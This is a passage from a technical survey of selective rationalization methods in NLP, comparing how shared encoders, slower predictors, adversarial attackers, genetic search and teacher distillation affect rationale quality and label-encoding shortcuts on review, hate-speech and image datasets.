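One could find out which problem a model has by training a new predictor on a better selection, such as the text that annotators marked, and comparing its loss with the existing model's. If the new loss is lower, the existing model is stuck, and a training method that escapes poor equilibria should help. If the new loss is the same or higher, the training objective favors the bad selection or at least doesn't penalize it. Better optimization won't fix that, so researchers have to change the objective or limit what the predictor can learn from a meaningless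 selection.

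## Restraining the predictor and questioning the objective (2022 to 2025)

Training can get stuck on a bad selection only if the predictor adapts to it before the generator finds a better one. The experiments in *FR* suggest that this often happens. The researchers trained the 2016 model on smell ratings and varied each network's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Rationale F1 was usually higher when the predictor's rate was lower than the generator's, and highest when it was about a fifth of the generator's.

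The predictor has the easier task because it can immediately start fitting any fragment to its label, while the generator learns only from the predictor's output. By the time the generator has learned anything useful, the predictor may already depend on the generator's early random selections.

### One encoder for both parts

Tuning two learning rates by hand takes a lot of work, so *FR* instead proposes Folded Rationalization, in which the generator and predictor share one encoder, the recurrent network that turns words into vectors. The encoder first processes the whole review, and a linear layer converts each word's vector into a selection probability. The same encoder then processes only the selected words, and a second linear layer converts the result into a label. The second pass starts from the raw words, so unselected words still can't reach the predictor. The model has about half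 as many parameters as one with two separate encoders.

Sharing the encoder should help in two ways. The predictor now shares most of its weights with the generator, so neither can get far ahead of the other in training. The encoder also has to process complete reviews for the generator, so it can't as easily specialize in the fragments the generator happened to select first.

*FR* also offers a proof that the shared encoder can't tell one meaningless rationale from another. It calls a word uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the probability of the label unchanged. The argument then has four steps:

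1. Adding an uninformative word to a review does not change the prediction of a perfectly trained model.
2. The generator must therefore select the same other words as before, and the encoder must give them the same vectors.
3. This is possible only if the encoder's running summary stays the same when it reads an uninformative word.
4. All rationales that consist of uninformative words therefore produce the same summary, and the predictor gives them all the same label.

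The second step doesn't follow from the first. Two different rationales can lead to the same prediction, and two different vectors can lead to the same selection probability, because the linear layer reduces each vector to a single score. A flexible enough shared encoder could still learn the comma and full-stop code. It would encode the class when given the full review and the punctuation mark when given the rationale. The proof also assumes perfect training, a limitation that *FR* acknowledges, while the trap forms when training is far from perfect.

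The experiments are more convincing. Compared with the 2016 model, sharing the encoder raised rationale F1 on beer reviews from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for smell, but only from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate. In a test with three recurrent layers on the cleanliness aspect of hotel reviews, F1 was 9.4 with separate encoders and 38.3 with a fully shared one, although both models predicted the label with 97.0 percent accuracy.

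The shared encoder helps less when the wrong text contains real sentiment. In one failure that *FR* lists, the model had to judge a hotel's cleanliness and selected text about the breakfast and the friendly staff. That text is still informative about the label because guests who like one thing about a hotel tend to like others, so the argument about uninformative words doesn't apply.

### A slower predictor

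Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, returned to separate encoders and slowed the predictor's learning. Their method, DR, sets the predictor's learning rate to the generator's rate multiplied by the share of the text that the generator selects. If the generator selects 15 percent of a review, the predictor learns at 15 percent of the generator's rate. They reason that a predictor given only part of the evidence should be updated more cautiously. They describe this rule as a heuristic, and in their tests almost any slower rate for the predictor improved the rationales.

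Their theoretical case uses the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply a function's output can change when its input changes. Let f(Z) be the predictor's probability that a rationale Z is positive, and let d(Z, Z′) be the distance in meaning between two rationales. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|f(Z) − f(Z′)| ≤ L · d(Z, Z′)

holds for every pair of rationales. Now take a rationale Z₁ from a positive review and a rationale Z₀ from a negative one. If the predictor's errors on them are ε₁ = 1 − f(Z₁) and ε₀ = f(Z₀), the two outputs differ by 1 − ε₀ − ε₁. Therefore

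d(Z₁, Z₀) ≥ (1 − ε₀ − ε₁) / L

A predictor with a small L can be accurate only on rationales that are far apart. Suppose a comma and a full stop are 0.1 apart. If L is 2, the predictor's outputs for them can differ by at most 0.2, for example 0.6 and 0.4, so the code hardly works. If L is 10, the outputs can be 0 and 1.

The last step links the distance between rationales to whether they are informative. On hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues found that human-marked rationales from positive and negative reviews were much farther apart on average than randomly selected text. They therefore assume that when a positive and a negative rationale are more than some distance apart, both are very probably informative. It follows that an accurate predictor with a small enough L must be receiving informative rationales.

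The argument depends largely on this assumption. Two neutral words such as "bottle" and "yesterday" can also be far apart, so a generator could use them as a code without needing a steep predictor. Praise and criticism of a beer's taste are far apart too, so a small L doesn't stop the model from using taste to predict the smell rating.

The connection with learning rates comes from rearranging the inequality:

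ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ 1 − L · d(Z₁, Z₀)

Training can lower the errors by increasing either L, which the predictor controls, or the distance, which the generator controls through its selections. If the predictor learns more slowly, more of the improvement has to come from better selections. Liu and colleagues' estimate of L grew explosively when they trained the predictor faster than the generator, and stayed much smaller when they trained it more slowly.

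They also limited L directly with spectral normalization, which rescales a weight matrix so that it can't stretch its inputs by more than a set factor. Applying it to the linear layer of the 2016 model's predictor raised rationale F1 by 2.4 to 3.6 points on the three beer aspects. Accuracy fell on all three, by as much as 5.4 points on palate, so a fixed limit seems to deprive the predictor of some ability it needs.

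The table compares rationale F1 for the two models and their baselines. The first two rows come from *FR*, and the others come from Liu and colleagues, who reran the 2016 model on beer reviews only.

| Model | Beer: appearance | Beer: smell | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
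| Shared encoder | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| 2016 model, rerun | 73.2 | 64.9 | 61.5 | – | – | – |
| DR | 84.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 57.0 | 47.2 | 41.8 |

DR improves on the 2016 model by a wide margin without adding any network or loss term, which strongly supports the idea that the predictor normally learns too fast. Its advantage over the shared encoder is much smaller. On smell, that advantage is 3.9 points, less than the 6.8-point difference between the two runs of the 2016 model.

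DR also did well from deliberately bad starting points. After 20 training passes on first sentences, its palate model reached an F1 of 61.0, compared with 52.9 for the shared encoder and 0.6 for both the 2016 model and A2R, the 2021 model with a second predictor. But the 2016 model and A2R select one whole sentence, while DR and the shared encoder select words. A generator that can pick words from several sentences gives its predictor some training on all of them, which should make it easier to recover from a bad start.

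In the test where the generator starts out signalling the label through a review's first word, all the models selected words. With the strongest signal, rationale F1 was 8.8 for the 2016 model, 51.0 for the shared encoder and 59.7 for DR, while accuracy was 87.6, 84.8 and 81.8 percent, respectively. A developer choosing among these models by accuracy would have picked the 2016 model, which had by far the worst rationales.

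### Three other restraints from 2023

Wei Liu, the first author of both papers, also led a 2023 project that trains several different generators with one predictor. This gives the predictor a wider range of text early in training, so one generator's consistently poor selections influence it less. The project also aimed to reduce the effect of misleading correlations in the data.

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown add noise to the selected rationale during training. If the predictor relies on a single full stop, random changes to the rationale make that signal unreliable, while evidence spread over a phrase is more likely to survive. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared this method with the 2016 model in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* and found mixed results. With about 10 percent of the words selected, rationale F1 was higher with noise on beer appearance (56.2 against 48.8) but lower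 on palate (46.2 against 58.7). On hotel reviews, noise improved all three aspects.

A third approach aligns the rationale with a model of the full text by training a classifier on complete reviews, then using it to check whether the selected words still indicate the label. The classifier never trains on the generator's selections, so it cannot learn a code from them. However, it may misjudge good fragments because it has not trained on short fragments.

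### Why pre-trained language models can make it worse

Most of these experiments use small recurrent networks with about 200 units per layer. In several tests, large pre-trained language models such as BERT chose much worse rationales, which is surprising because they understand text better. Liu and colleagues compared rationale F1 on beer appearance across different encoders, including ELECTRA, another pre-trained language model. They took some of the figures from earlier papers.

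| Model | Small recurrent network | ELECTRA | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| Shared encoder | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| DR | 84.5 | 87.2 | 85.0 |

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the cause in how these models represent words. Every layer of BERT mixes information between all the words in a text. By the last layer, the words' vectors may have become so alike that the generator can hardly distinguish "gorgeous" from the comma beside it. Yuan and colleagues call this homogeneity. They measured it by adding up the variance of each vector component across the words of a text. In the base and large versions of three pre-trained models, the total was much smaller at the last layer than at the others.

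They also found that BERT picks up more of the correlation between aspects than a recurrent classifier does. They trained one of each to predict appearance ratings equally well, then tested both on smell and palate ratings without further training. BERT scored higher on both. When a model has learned to rely on general praise, training pushes it less strongly to select text about the right aspect.

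Yuan and colleagues counted a review as an outright failure if the model predicted the right label but its rationale recovered at most 20 percent of the human-marked text and at least 30 percent of the rationale's tokens were punctuation marks, articles, prepositions, pronouns or conjunctions. By this definition, a BERT version of the 2016 model failed on 47.7 percent of reviews. But many ordinary English phrases contain that many function words. Raising the 30 percent threshold to 50 percent lowered the failure rate to 12.4 percent, which is probably a better estimate of how often the selections were close to meaningless.

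Their remedy, PLMR, divides one language model between the two parts. In the 12-layer BERT version, the first seven layers form the generator and the other five form the predictor, so the generator selects words while their vectors are still distinct. The generator's last two layers discard unneeded words in stages. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text. With about 10 percent of the words selected, PLMR's rationale F1 on smell was 64.0, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier BERT model and 32.0 for the 2016 model with BERT. Without the losses that use the full text, F1 was still 59.5, so most of the improvement came from the new generator.

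Dividing a language model in this way may break the exclusion guarantee. Yuan and colleagues write the rationale as the mask multiplied by the input words, but their generator applies its masks to vectors in which several layers have already mixed information from different words. If the predictor's layers continue from those vectors, as they would in an ordinary BERT model, the vectors for the selected words carry information from the discarded ones. A high rationale F1 would then show that the selected words match human annotations, but not that the prediction depended on those words alone.

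Homogeneity can't be the whole explanation, because DR reached an F1 of 85.0 with BERT only by slowing the predictor. A language model can fit a few arbitrary tokens very quickly, which may be enough to cause the collapse. However, the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues used beer reviews with strongly correlated aspect ratings, while Liu and colleagues used the filtered reviews from 2016.

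### How selection creates a correlation

A predictor that learns slowly is less likely to adapt to a meaningless selection, but it can still do so if the selection itself predicts the label. Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 how this can happen even when the selected words are unrelated to the label in the original data.

The following example is an original calculation, not a published result. Positive and negative texts are equally common, and every text contains both "the" and "and". Neither word indicates anything about the label, so a person who knows only that a text contains "the" should give "positive" a probability of 0.5. Now suppose that the generator selects "the" in 90 percent of positive texts and 10 percent of negative ones, and selects "and" in the rest. When the predictor receives "the", the probability that the text is positive is

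(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The predictor is right to assign this probability to "positive". Its average loss is 0.325, compared with 0.693 for guessing, even though its only input is a word that appears in every text.

Training then strengthens the pattern. In a positive text, selecting "the" now has a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.105, while selecting "and" has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.303, so the generator learns to select "the" in a larger share of positive texts. Even an initial split of 55 to 45 would be enough to start this process, because the losses would be 0.598 and 0.799, which still favors selecting "the".

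Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion of two probabilities. The training objective is supposed to use P(Y | Z), the probability of the label given the words in the rationale, but training can only estimate P(Y | Z, g), where g is the generator that selected those words. In the example, P(Y | Z) is 0.5 and P(Y | Z, g) is 0.9. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath used the same gap to define encoding in 2024. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues adds an account of how the gap can arise by accident and then grow.

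To support this account, the researchers trained a generator only on the length and switching penalties, so that it selected about 10 percent of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these random selections reached about 95 percent accuracy on smell ratings in the training data, nearly matching a predictor trained on full reviews. When the full-text predictor was given the same fragments, it was right only about 58 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

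However, this predictor did not do well on new reviews. In the worked example, the pattern would also hold for new reviews, as long as the same generator selected the words. A selection that ignores the label creates no such pattern, so the high training accuracy is more likely to reflect memorization. Ten percent of a review is about 14 words, which is often enough to recognize one review among the roughly 30,000 in the training set. The experiment shows how easily a predictor can fit noise, which supports the diagnosis in *FR*, but it is weaker evidence that selection creates a correlation that holds for new reviews.

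### Attacking the predictor

Liu and colleagues propose a more direct test. They add a third network, the attacker, which selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that "the" means positive, the attacker only has to select "the" from negative reviews. The attacker will usually fail against a predictor that relies on "gorgeous", because few negative reviews contain the word.

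The attacker succeeded very often against the 2016 model on all three beer aspects. This is good evidence that the predictor relied on text found in both classes, though such text isn't always meaningless. A negative review may praise one aspect of a beer, and an attacker that selects this praise will also flip the label.

The remedy, called A2I, trains the predictor to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects. For two classes, the networks have these objectives:

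attacker: minimize the loss for the wrong label on the attacker's selection

generator and predictor: minimize the loss for the correct label on the generator's selection

predictor only: also minimize the loss for a 50–50 prediction on the attacker's selection

Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the other two networks.

With the same two neutral words, this raises the loss of a perfected code from zero to 0.288. Suppose the generator selects "the" in every positive text and the attacker selects "the" in every negative text. The predictor then receives the word equally often with targets of 1 and 0.5, so its best output is 0.75, which gives the code a loss of −log 0.75.

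A genuine clue fares better. If "gorgeous" appears in 30 percent of positive texts and 5 percent of negative ones, and both networks select it whenever they can, the best output is

(0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5) / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.93

Liu and colleagues derive this kind of result to show that their method doesn't destroy real evidence. They prove that the predictor's confidence in a genuine clue is at least 0.75 if the clue is at least as common in its own class as in the other. The same formula gives exactly 0.75 for a neutral word that appears everywhere. The method therefore makes a code less attractive than good evidence, but doesn't rule out codes.

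The trained models don't seem to have learned such a code. If the predictor gave "the" a 0.75 probability of being positive, nearly every attack would succeed, but the measured success rate with A2I was around 50 percent.

Adding A2I improved rationale F1 in all 12 text settings, for both the 2016 model and the shared encoder. The table gives the results for beer reviews.

| Aspect | Share selected | 2016 model | 2016 model with A2I | Shared encoder | Shared encoder with A2I |
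|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Appearance | 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Appearance | 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Smell | 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Smell | 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Smell | 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Palate | 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Palate | 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Palate | 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |

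All the text results use a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that 12 settings are enough to rule out luck, and improvements in all of them are hard to explain by chance. But the size of each gain is uncertain, since many are only two or three points. On two graph datasets, where they averaged five seeds, A2I raised the 2016 model's F1 from 36.4 to 40.0 on one and from 43.2 to 44.6 on the other. The standard deviations ranged from 2.5 to 3.8 points, so the second gain could easily be noise.

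### When the objective favors the wrong feature

Slower predictors, shared encoders and attackers all keep the basic aim of choosing the rationale that best predicts the label. In terms of information, this means maximizing

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | Z) is what remains once the rationale is known. The name for this is the maximum mutual information objective. If a spurious feature, one that merely happens to go along with the label, scores highest on this measure, then better training will only find it more reliably.

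A length limit can make the objective favor a feature that only correlates with the label over the features that determine it. Suppose a text contains three remarks, each equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the label follows the majority. Any single remark matches the label 75 percent of the time. The text also contains a brand name that has no influence on the label but matches it 80 percent of the time. If the generator may select only one item, the brand name scores highest on the objective, but if it may select three, the remarks score highest because together they determine the label.

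Poor selections don't always come from the objective, however. In the 2021 experiment with a badly trained predictor, a normally trained model predicted the palate rating more accurately than the one that kept selecting sentences about appearance, so better training could have led to a better selection.

Invariant rationalization, which Chang and three colleagues proposed in 2020, adds to the objective a condition that the relationship between the rationale and the label be the same in every environment, such as reviews from different websites. If the brand name matches the label 90 percent of the time on one site and 70 percent on another, the brand name fails the condition even though it is a good predictor overall. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the method had a rationale F1 of 44.1 on beer smell, slightly better than the 2016 model's 41.8.

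This condition works only if the data come from environments in which the misleading correlation differs. It also misses the correlations that selection creates. A generator can select "the" for positive examples and "and" for negative ones on every website, which keeps the relationship between rationale and label the same.

Minimum conditional dependence, a criterion from 2023, applies to the unselected text instead. Given the rationale, the rest of the review should add as little information as possible about the label. If the model selects the brand name and leaves out the three remarks, the remarks still help to predict the label, so the criterion penalizes the selection. For rationales of about 10 percent of the text, Yuan and colleagues list a rationale F1 of 65.8 for this method on beer smell and 52.1 for the shared encoder, both taken from the paper that proposed the criterion.

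In theory, though, the new criterion may not differ from the old one. If we measure dependence as mutual information, the chain rule gives

I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z)

The left side is the information the full text contains about the label, which the generator can't change, so minimizing the second term on the right is the same as maximizing the first. With a limit of one item, the criterion would also choose the brand name over a single remark. The large improvement in F1 probably comes from how the method trains its networks rather than from a different ideal rationale.

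*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) moves further away from prediction. Liu and colleagues describe replacing the usual prediction loss with the norm of the network's final-layer representation, the length of the vector it produces for a rationale. A rationale then scores well if the network responds to it strongly, whether or not it makes the prediction more accurate.

Such a measure could help with a different weakness of mutual information, which rises less with each additional piece of evidence. Suppose a review contains several independent clues, each of which matches the label 90 percent of the time. The first clue provides 0.37 units of information, the second adds 0.15 and the third 0.08, although all three are equally good evidence. A generator with a penalty on length may select only the first. Human annotators tend to mark all of them, so this could explain some of the low recall on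 long reviews. But a strong response doesn't by itself show that a feature is relevant, since a network can also respond strongly to a spurious one.

### Shared authors and benchmarks

Wei Liu is the first author of seven of the works discussed here: the papers on the shared encoder, the slower predictor, multiple generators, full-text alignment, minimum conditional dependence, the attacker and the representation norm. Several co-authors also appear repeatedly. The group benefits from reusing its settings and can build each method on the last, but much of the evidence therefore comes from one set of code and one way of tuning the baselines.

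The baseline scores vary considerably even within the group. On beer smell, the 2016 model's rationale F1 is 58.1 in *FR*, 64.9 in the paper on slower predictors and 49.8 in the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, where the model selected a somewhat larger share of the text. This 15-point range is as large as most of the improvements the three papers report.

Nearly all the text experiments use the same beer and hotel reviews. The annotated beer reviews used to compute F1 are almost all positive. *FR* reports 923 positive and 13 negative reviews for appearance, 848 and 29 for smell, and 785 and 20 for palate. A model could select nonsense for every negative review and lose at most about three points of F1, so these scores barely measure how well any method explains a negative judgment of a beer. The hotel annotations are balanced, but they cover only 200 reviews per aspect, and the best F1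 scores on them are much lower.

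## Search, teachers and single models in place of two-player training (2020s)

Slower predictors, shared encoders and attackers all leave the generator learning from a predictor that is still changing. In December 2024, Ruggeri and Signorelli published GenSPP (genetic select-then-predict), which avoids this. Instead of training a generator by gradient, it keeps a population of generators, trains a new predictor for each, and makes new generators from those that score well.

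### Breeding generators

A genetic algorithm improves a set of candidate solutions by keeping good ones, mixing them and adding random changes. In GenSPP, a candidate is the complete list of one generator's weights, and the population has 50 candidates. The search works as follows:

1. For each generator, keep its weights fixed and train a predictor from scratch on its selections, for three passes through the data.
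2. Score the generator by its predictor's loss and by how short and unbroken its selections are.
3. Pair up generators, choosing high scorers more often, and make 50 new ones by swapping parts of the paired weight lists.
4. Add a little random noise to the new weights, then train predictors for the new generators and score them too.
5. Keep the 25 best of all 100 generators and draw 25 more at random, again favoring high scores.

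Steps 3 to 5 repeat for 100 generations, so one run trains 50 + 100 × 50 = 5,050 predictors. The generator needs no gradient, so its mask can be zeros and ones without any smooth approximation.

The score combines the predictor's loss L with a penalty Ω for long or broken selections, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

quality = √((1 − Ω) · (1 − min(L, 1)))

Adding the two costs would give the same total to a generator with L = 0 and Ω = 1, which predicts perfectly from far too much text, and to one with 0.5 on both. The square root gives the first a quality of 0 and the second 0.5. A generator is also supposed to fail outright if its predictor's loss exceeds a set limit. (The paper's printed formulas give such generators the highest possible fitness, which must be a slip.)

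GenSPP addresses interlocking by training a fresh predictor for each generator. In the earlier example with two sentences, a predictor trained only on the weaker sentence had a loss of 0.693 on the better one, so switching to the better sentence raised the loss. In GenSPP, the predictor can reach a loss of 0.199 if its generator selects the better sentence, but only 0.500 if it selects the weaker one. The better selection therefore scores higher as soon as the search tries it.

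### Results on strings and hate speech

Ruggeri and Signorelli chose not to use the usual beer and hotel reviews. They object that some reviews appear in both the training and the test data, that the test sets contain only 200 to 800 examples, and that only one person marked each rationale, although the choice is subjective.

The GenSPP experiments used two other datasets. One consists of artificial strings of 20 characters, each containing exactly one of the patterns "aba", "baa" and "abc", and the model has to identify which one. The other, HateXplain, has about 20,000 social media posts, each marked by at least three annotators, and the model has to separate hateful or offensive posts from normal ones. The table compares GenSPP with four models trained by gradient descent, including G-RAT, in which a network with soft attention guides the generator. Label scores are macro-averaged F1.

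| Model | Strings: label F1 | Strings: rationale F1 | Strings: characters selected | Posts: label F1 | Posts: rationale F1 | Posts: words selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 99.8 | 54.1 | 2.96 | 72.1 | 31.2 | 3.46 |
| Multiple generators | 99.9 | 50.3 | 3.01 | 71.1 | 29.4 | 3.42 |
| Minimum conditional dependence | 99.9 | 65.7 | 3.04 | 70.4 | 27.9 | 3.50 |
| G-RAT | 99.4 | 50.2 | 2.96 | 73.9 | 36.2 | 3.34 |
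| GenSPP | 99.0 | 76.0 | 2.29 | 69.7 | 42.6 | 0.75 |

GenSPP had the best rationale F1 on both datasets, and its scores hardly varied between runs. On the string dataset, the standard deviation of its rationale F1 was 0.6 points, compared with 11.2 for the model with multiple generators.

Part of GenSPP's lead in rationale F1 on the posts comes from the length of the rationales. The annotators' merged marks cover an average of 1.6 words per post, so a model that has to select more than three words will include many unmarked ones. When Ruggeri and Signorelli set G-RAT to select 1.6 words, its rationale F1 rose to 40.4, only 2.2 points below GenSPP's, and its label F1 was 71.3, still higher than GenSPP's. G-RAT's standard deviation in that setting was 3.3 points, so the remaining difference may be small.

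### Does the search remove interlocking?

The claim holds in the sense that no generator is paired with a predictor fitted to another generator's selections. But Yu and colleagues proved that the loss can have a second low point even if the predictor is fully retrained after every change, for example when it has too little capacity to learn from both sentences. Fresh predictors don't remove that second low point, so GenSPP has to rely on mixing and random changes to move from one low point to the other, which makes an escape more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Three passes of training may also be too few for a predictor to learn from subtle evidence, in which case the search will favor clues that are quick to learn.

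Ruggeri and Signorelli tested whether models could recover from a bad start by first training a generator to signal the label through a text's first word. When the shared-encoder model started from a generator trained this way, its rationale F1 on the posts fell from 31.2 to 7.2, although its label F1 fell by only about a point. GenSPP reached a rationale F1 of 39.9 after 100 generations and 42.8 after 150. However, only one of GenSPP's 50 initial generators had this training, so the search could discard it. In a harder version, all 50 began as noisy copies of the badly trained generator, and GenSPP's label F1 on the posts was 66.4, compared with 67.0 when only one was badly trained.

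Training a fresh predictor does not prevent encoding, because it can learn a code as easily as an old one. On the posts, GenSPP learned to select nothing when a post was normal. Ruggeri and Signorelli present this as a flexibility that the other models lack, since those have to select a set share of the text. An empty selection looks natural to a reader, who would not expect a highlight in a harmless post, but the predictor receives no text and can't check that the post contains no insults. It can predict "normal" with confidence only because the generator has already classified the post, which is the code for a default class that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

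The scoring rule encourages this, because an empty selection has no length penalty. The limit on the predictor's loss was 0.6 for the posts, while guessing between two equally likely labels gives a loss of 0.693, so a generator could shorten its selections enough to reduce accuracy a lot and still meet the limit.

Every model's results on the strings show signs of a code between the generator and the predictor. Ruggeri and Signorelli added fragments of the other patterns to each string so that no part of a pattern would be enough to identify the class. GenSPP selected 2.29 characters on average, fewer than the three in a pattern, and some of those were wrong. Its predictor still identified the right class about 99 percent of the time. The other models selected three characters, many of them wrong, and classified the strings slightly more accurately. If the strings work as intended, the predictors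 must have inferred the missing information about the class from which characters the generator chose.

The method is also slow. A run on the posts took about 78 minutes, compared with 2.5 to 4.8 minutes for the other models, and these were tiny networks reading at most 30 words. GenSPP's generator and predictor together have about 4,300 parameters, while BERT has about 110 million. If training one predictor took an hour, training 5,050 of them would take 210 days on one machine. Ruggeri and Signorelli point out that many machines could train the predictors in parallel, but random changes are also much less efficient at improving millions of weights than a few thousand.

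### Learning from a stronger model's selections

Dai and Goebel keep joint training but add a teacher model. They suspected that the "chicken and egg" problem is worst for weak networks. Their method, REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation), first trains a select-predict model built on a large network to serve as the teacher. A smaller student model then learns from the teacher's selections and predictions as well as from the labels.

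The student minimizes

L = α · L_own + (1 − α) · L_teacher

The first part is ordinary joint training with a target length:

L_own = prediction loss + λ · (number selected − target number)²

The second part measures how far the student is from the teacher:

L_teacher = λ_R · Σₜ KL(Sₜ of teacher ‖ Sₜ of student) + τ² · KL(Y of teacher ‖ Y of student)

Here Sₜ is the pair of Gumbel-softmax values for selecting and dropping feature t, and Y is the set of class probabilities, both softened by the temperature τ. Dai and Goebel set α to 0.3 and λ_R to 0.5. The first term of L_teacher gives the student's generator a separate target for every feature, unlike the single loss for a whole mask.

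All these terms share one temperature, which falls during training. At step k of K it is

τ = 5 · (0.1 / 5)^(k/K)

so it starts at 5, reaches 0.71 halfway through and ends at 0.1. Suppose that the teacher's score is 2 for an image patch showing a dog's head and −2 for a patch of grass. Leaving out the random noise, the student's targets for selecting these patches are:

| Stage of training | Temperature | Dog's head | Grass |
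|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Halfway | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| End | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

REKD lowers the temperature τ of the teacher's signals during training, as researchers often do with the Gumbel-softmax, so the student first learns a mild preference and only later has to copy a firm choice. The factor τ² compensates for the small gradients that softened class probabilities produce at high temperatures. It also shrinks the prediction term as τ falls, so the teacher's selections matter more than its predictions towards the end.

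### What the teacher reveals about model size

Dai and Goebel tested REKD on IMDB film reviews and on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, with its images grouped into 20 classes. For the photographs they used vision transformers (ViT), which divide an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes words. The models selected about 15 percent of each image's 196 patches, or 29. For the reviews, which they cut to 256 tokens, they used BERT models, which selected about 10 percent of the tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

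| Data | Network | Full input | Joint training alone | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Base (teacher) | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Base (teacher) | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |
| IMDB | BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
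| IMDB | BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB | BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

On CIFAR-10, ViT Base lost 2.0 points when it used a rationale instead of the full image, ViT Small lost 9.2 and ViT Tiny lost 17.1. The gap between large and small networks grows as the selection gets smaller. ViT Base beat ViT Tiny by 1.6 points on full images, 2.0 points when both selected 75 percent of the patches, and 28.1 points when both selected about 5 percent.

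The results with a teacher suggest that the small networks lost points because they failed to learn which patches to select, not because they were unable to recognize an object from 29 patches. With the teacher, ViT Tiny selected as many patches as before and regained 13.9 of the 17.1 points it had lost, and ViT Small regained 7.9 of 9.2. Results also varied less between runs, with the standard deviation for ViT Tiny on CIFAR-10 falling from 5.4 points to 0.3.

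The experiments don't show which part was too weak, because each model's generator and predictor were the same size. Pairing a large generator with a small predictor, and the reverse, would help settle that. The effect also depends on the task, since even the smallest network lost only 1.4 points on IMDB.

Dai and Goebel also trained students with α = 0, which removes the labels and the length penalty and leaves only the teacher's signals. They compared the students' own loss, L_own, on images held out from training:

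| Data | Student | Joint training alone | Teacher only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Small | 0.344 | 0.159 | 0.145 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Tiny | 0.699 | 0.315 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Small | – | 0.634 | 0.563 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Tiny | – | 0.929 | 0.784 |

On CIFAR-10, the teacher alone accounts for about 93 percent of the improvement for ViT Small and about 90 percent for ViT Tiny. The student's joint training adds a smaller but consistent gain, and adds more on the harder task.

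Dai and Goebel liken the teacher-only setting to FRESH, but FRESH takes its selections from a classifier that reads the full text. REKD's teacher learned to select features alongside a predictor that saw only those features, so its selections had already proved useful to such a predictor. The good teacher-only results therefore don't show that FRESH's lack of feedback is harmless.

The teacher's two parts still have to be trained together without help. REKD moves the circular dependence to a larger network, which seems to handle it better on these tasks, but doesn't remove it. The choice of teacher also matters. ViT Base averaged 83.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the run used as the teacher scored 84.8 percent. With this teacher, ViT Small reached 84.5 percent, which is above ViT Base's average but slightly below the teacher's score.

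### Is accuracy the right measure?

Dai and Goebel judge all these rationales by accuracy at a fixed length. They argue that scoring by agreement with people would penalize a model that exposes a bias in its data, such as the one that predicted cancer from a hospital's name, or one that finds a real pattern nobody knew about. Measuring accuracy also requires no annotated rationales, which are often expensive.

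This is a good argument against relying on rationale F1 alone, but accuracy can't distinguish an informative selection from a coded one. For example, a generator could recognize 98 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs from all 196 patches, then select one of ten fixed sets of 29 patches, one for each class, whatever those patches show. The predictor would only have to learn which set stands for which class. The rationales would explain nothing, but the model would be 98 percent accurate at the required length and would beat every select-predict model in the CIFAR-10 results.

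The objection also applies to the results on model size. A larger generator is better at finding informative patches, but also at working out the class from the whole image and signalling it. Either ability would produce the same pattern of accuracy. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because, in earlier tests, the 2016 model chose much worse rationales with BERT than with a small recurrent network.

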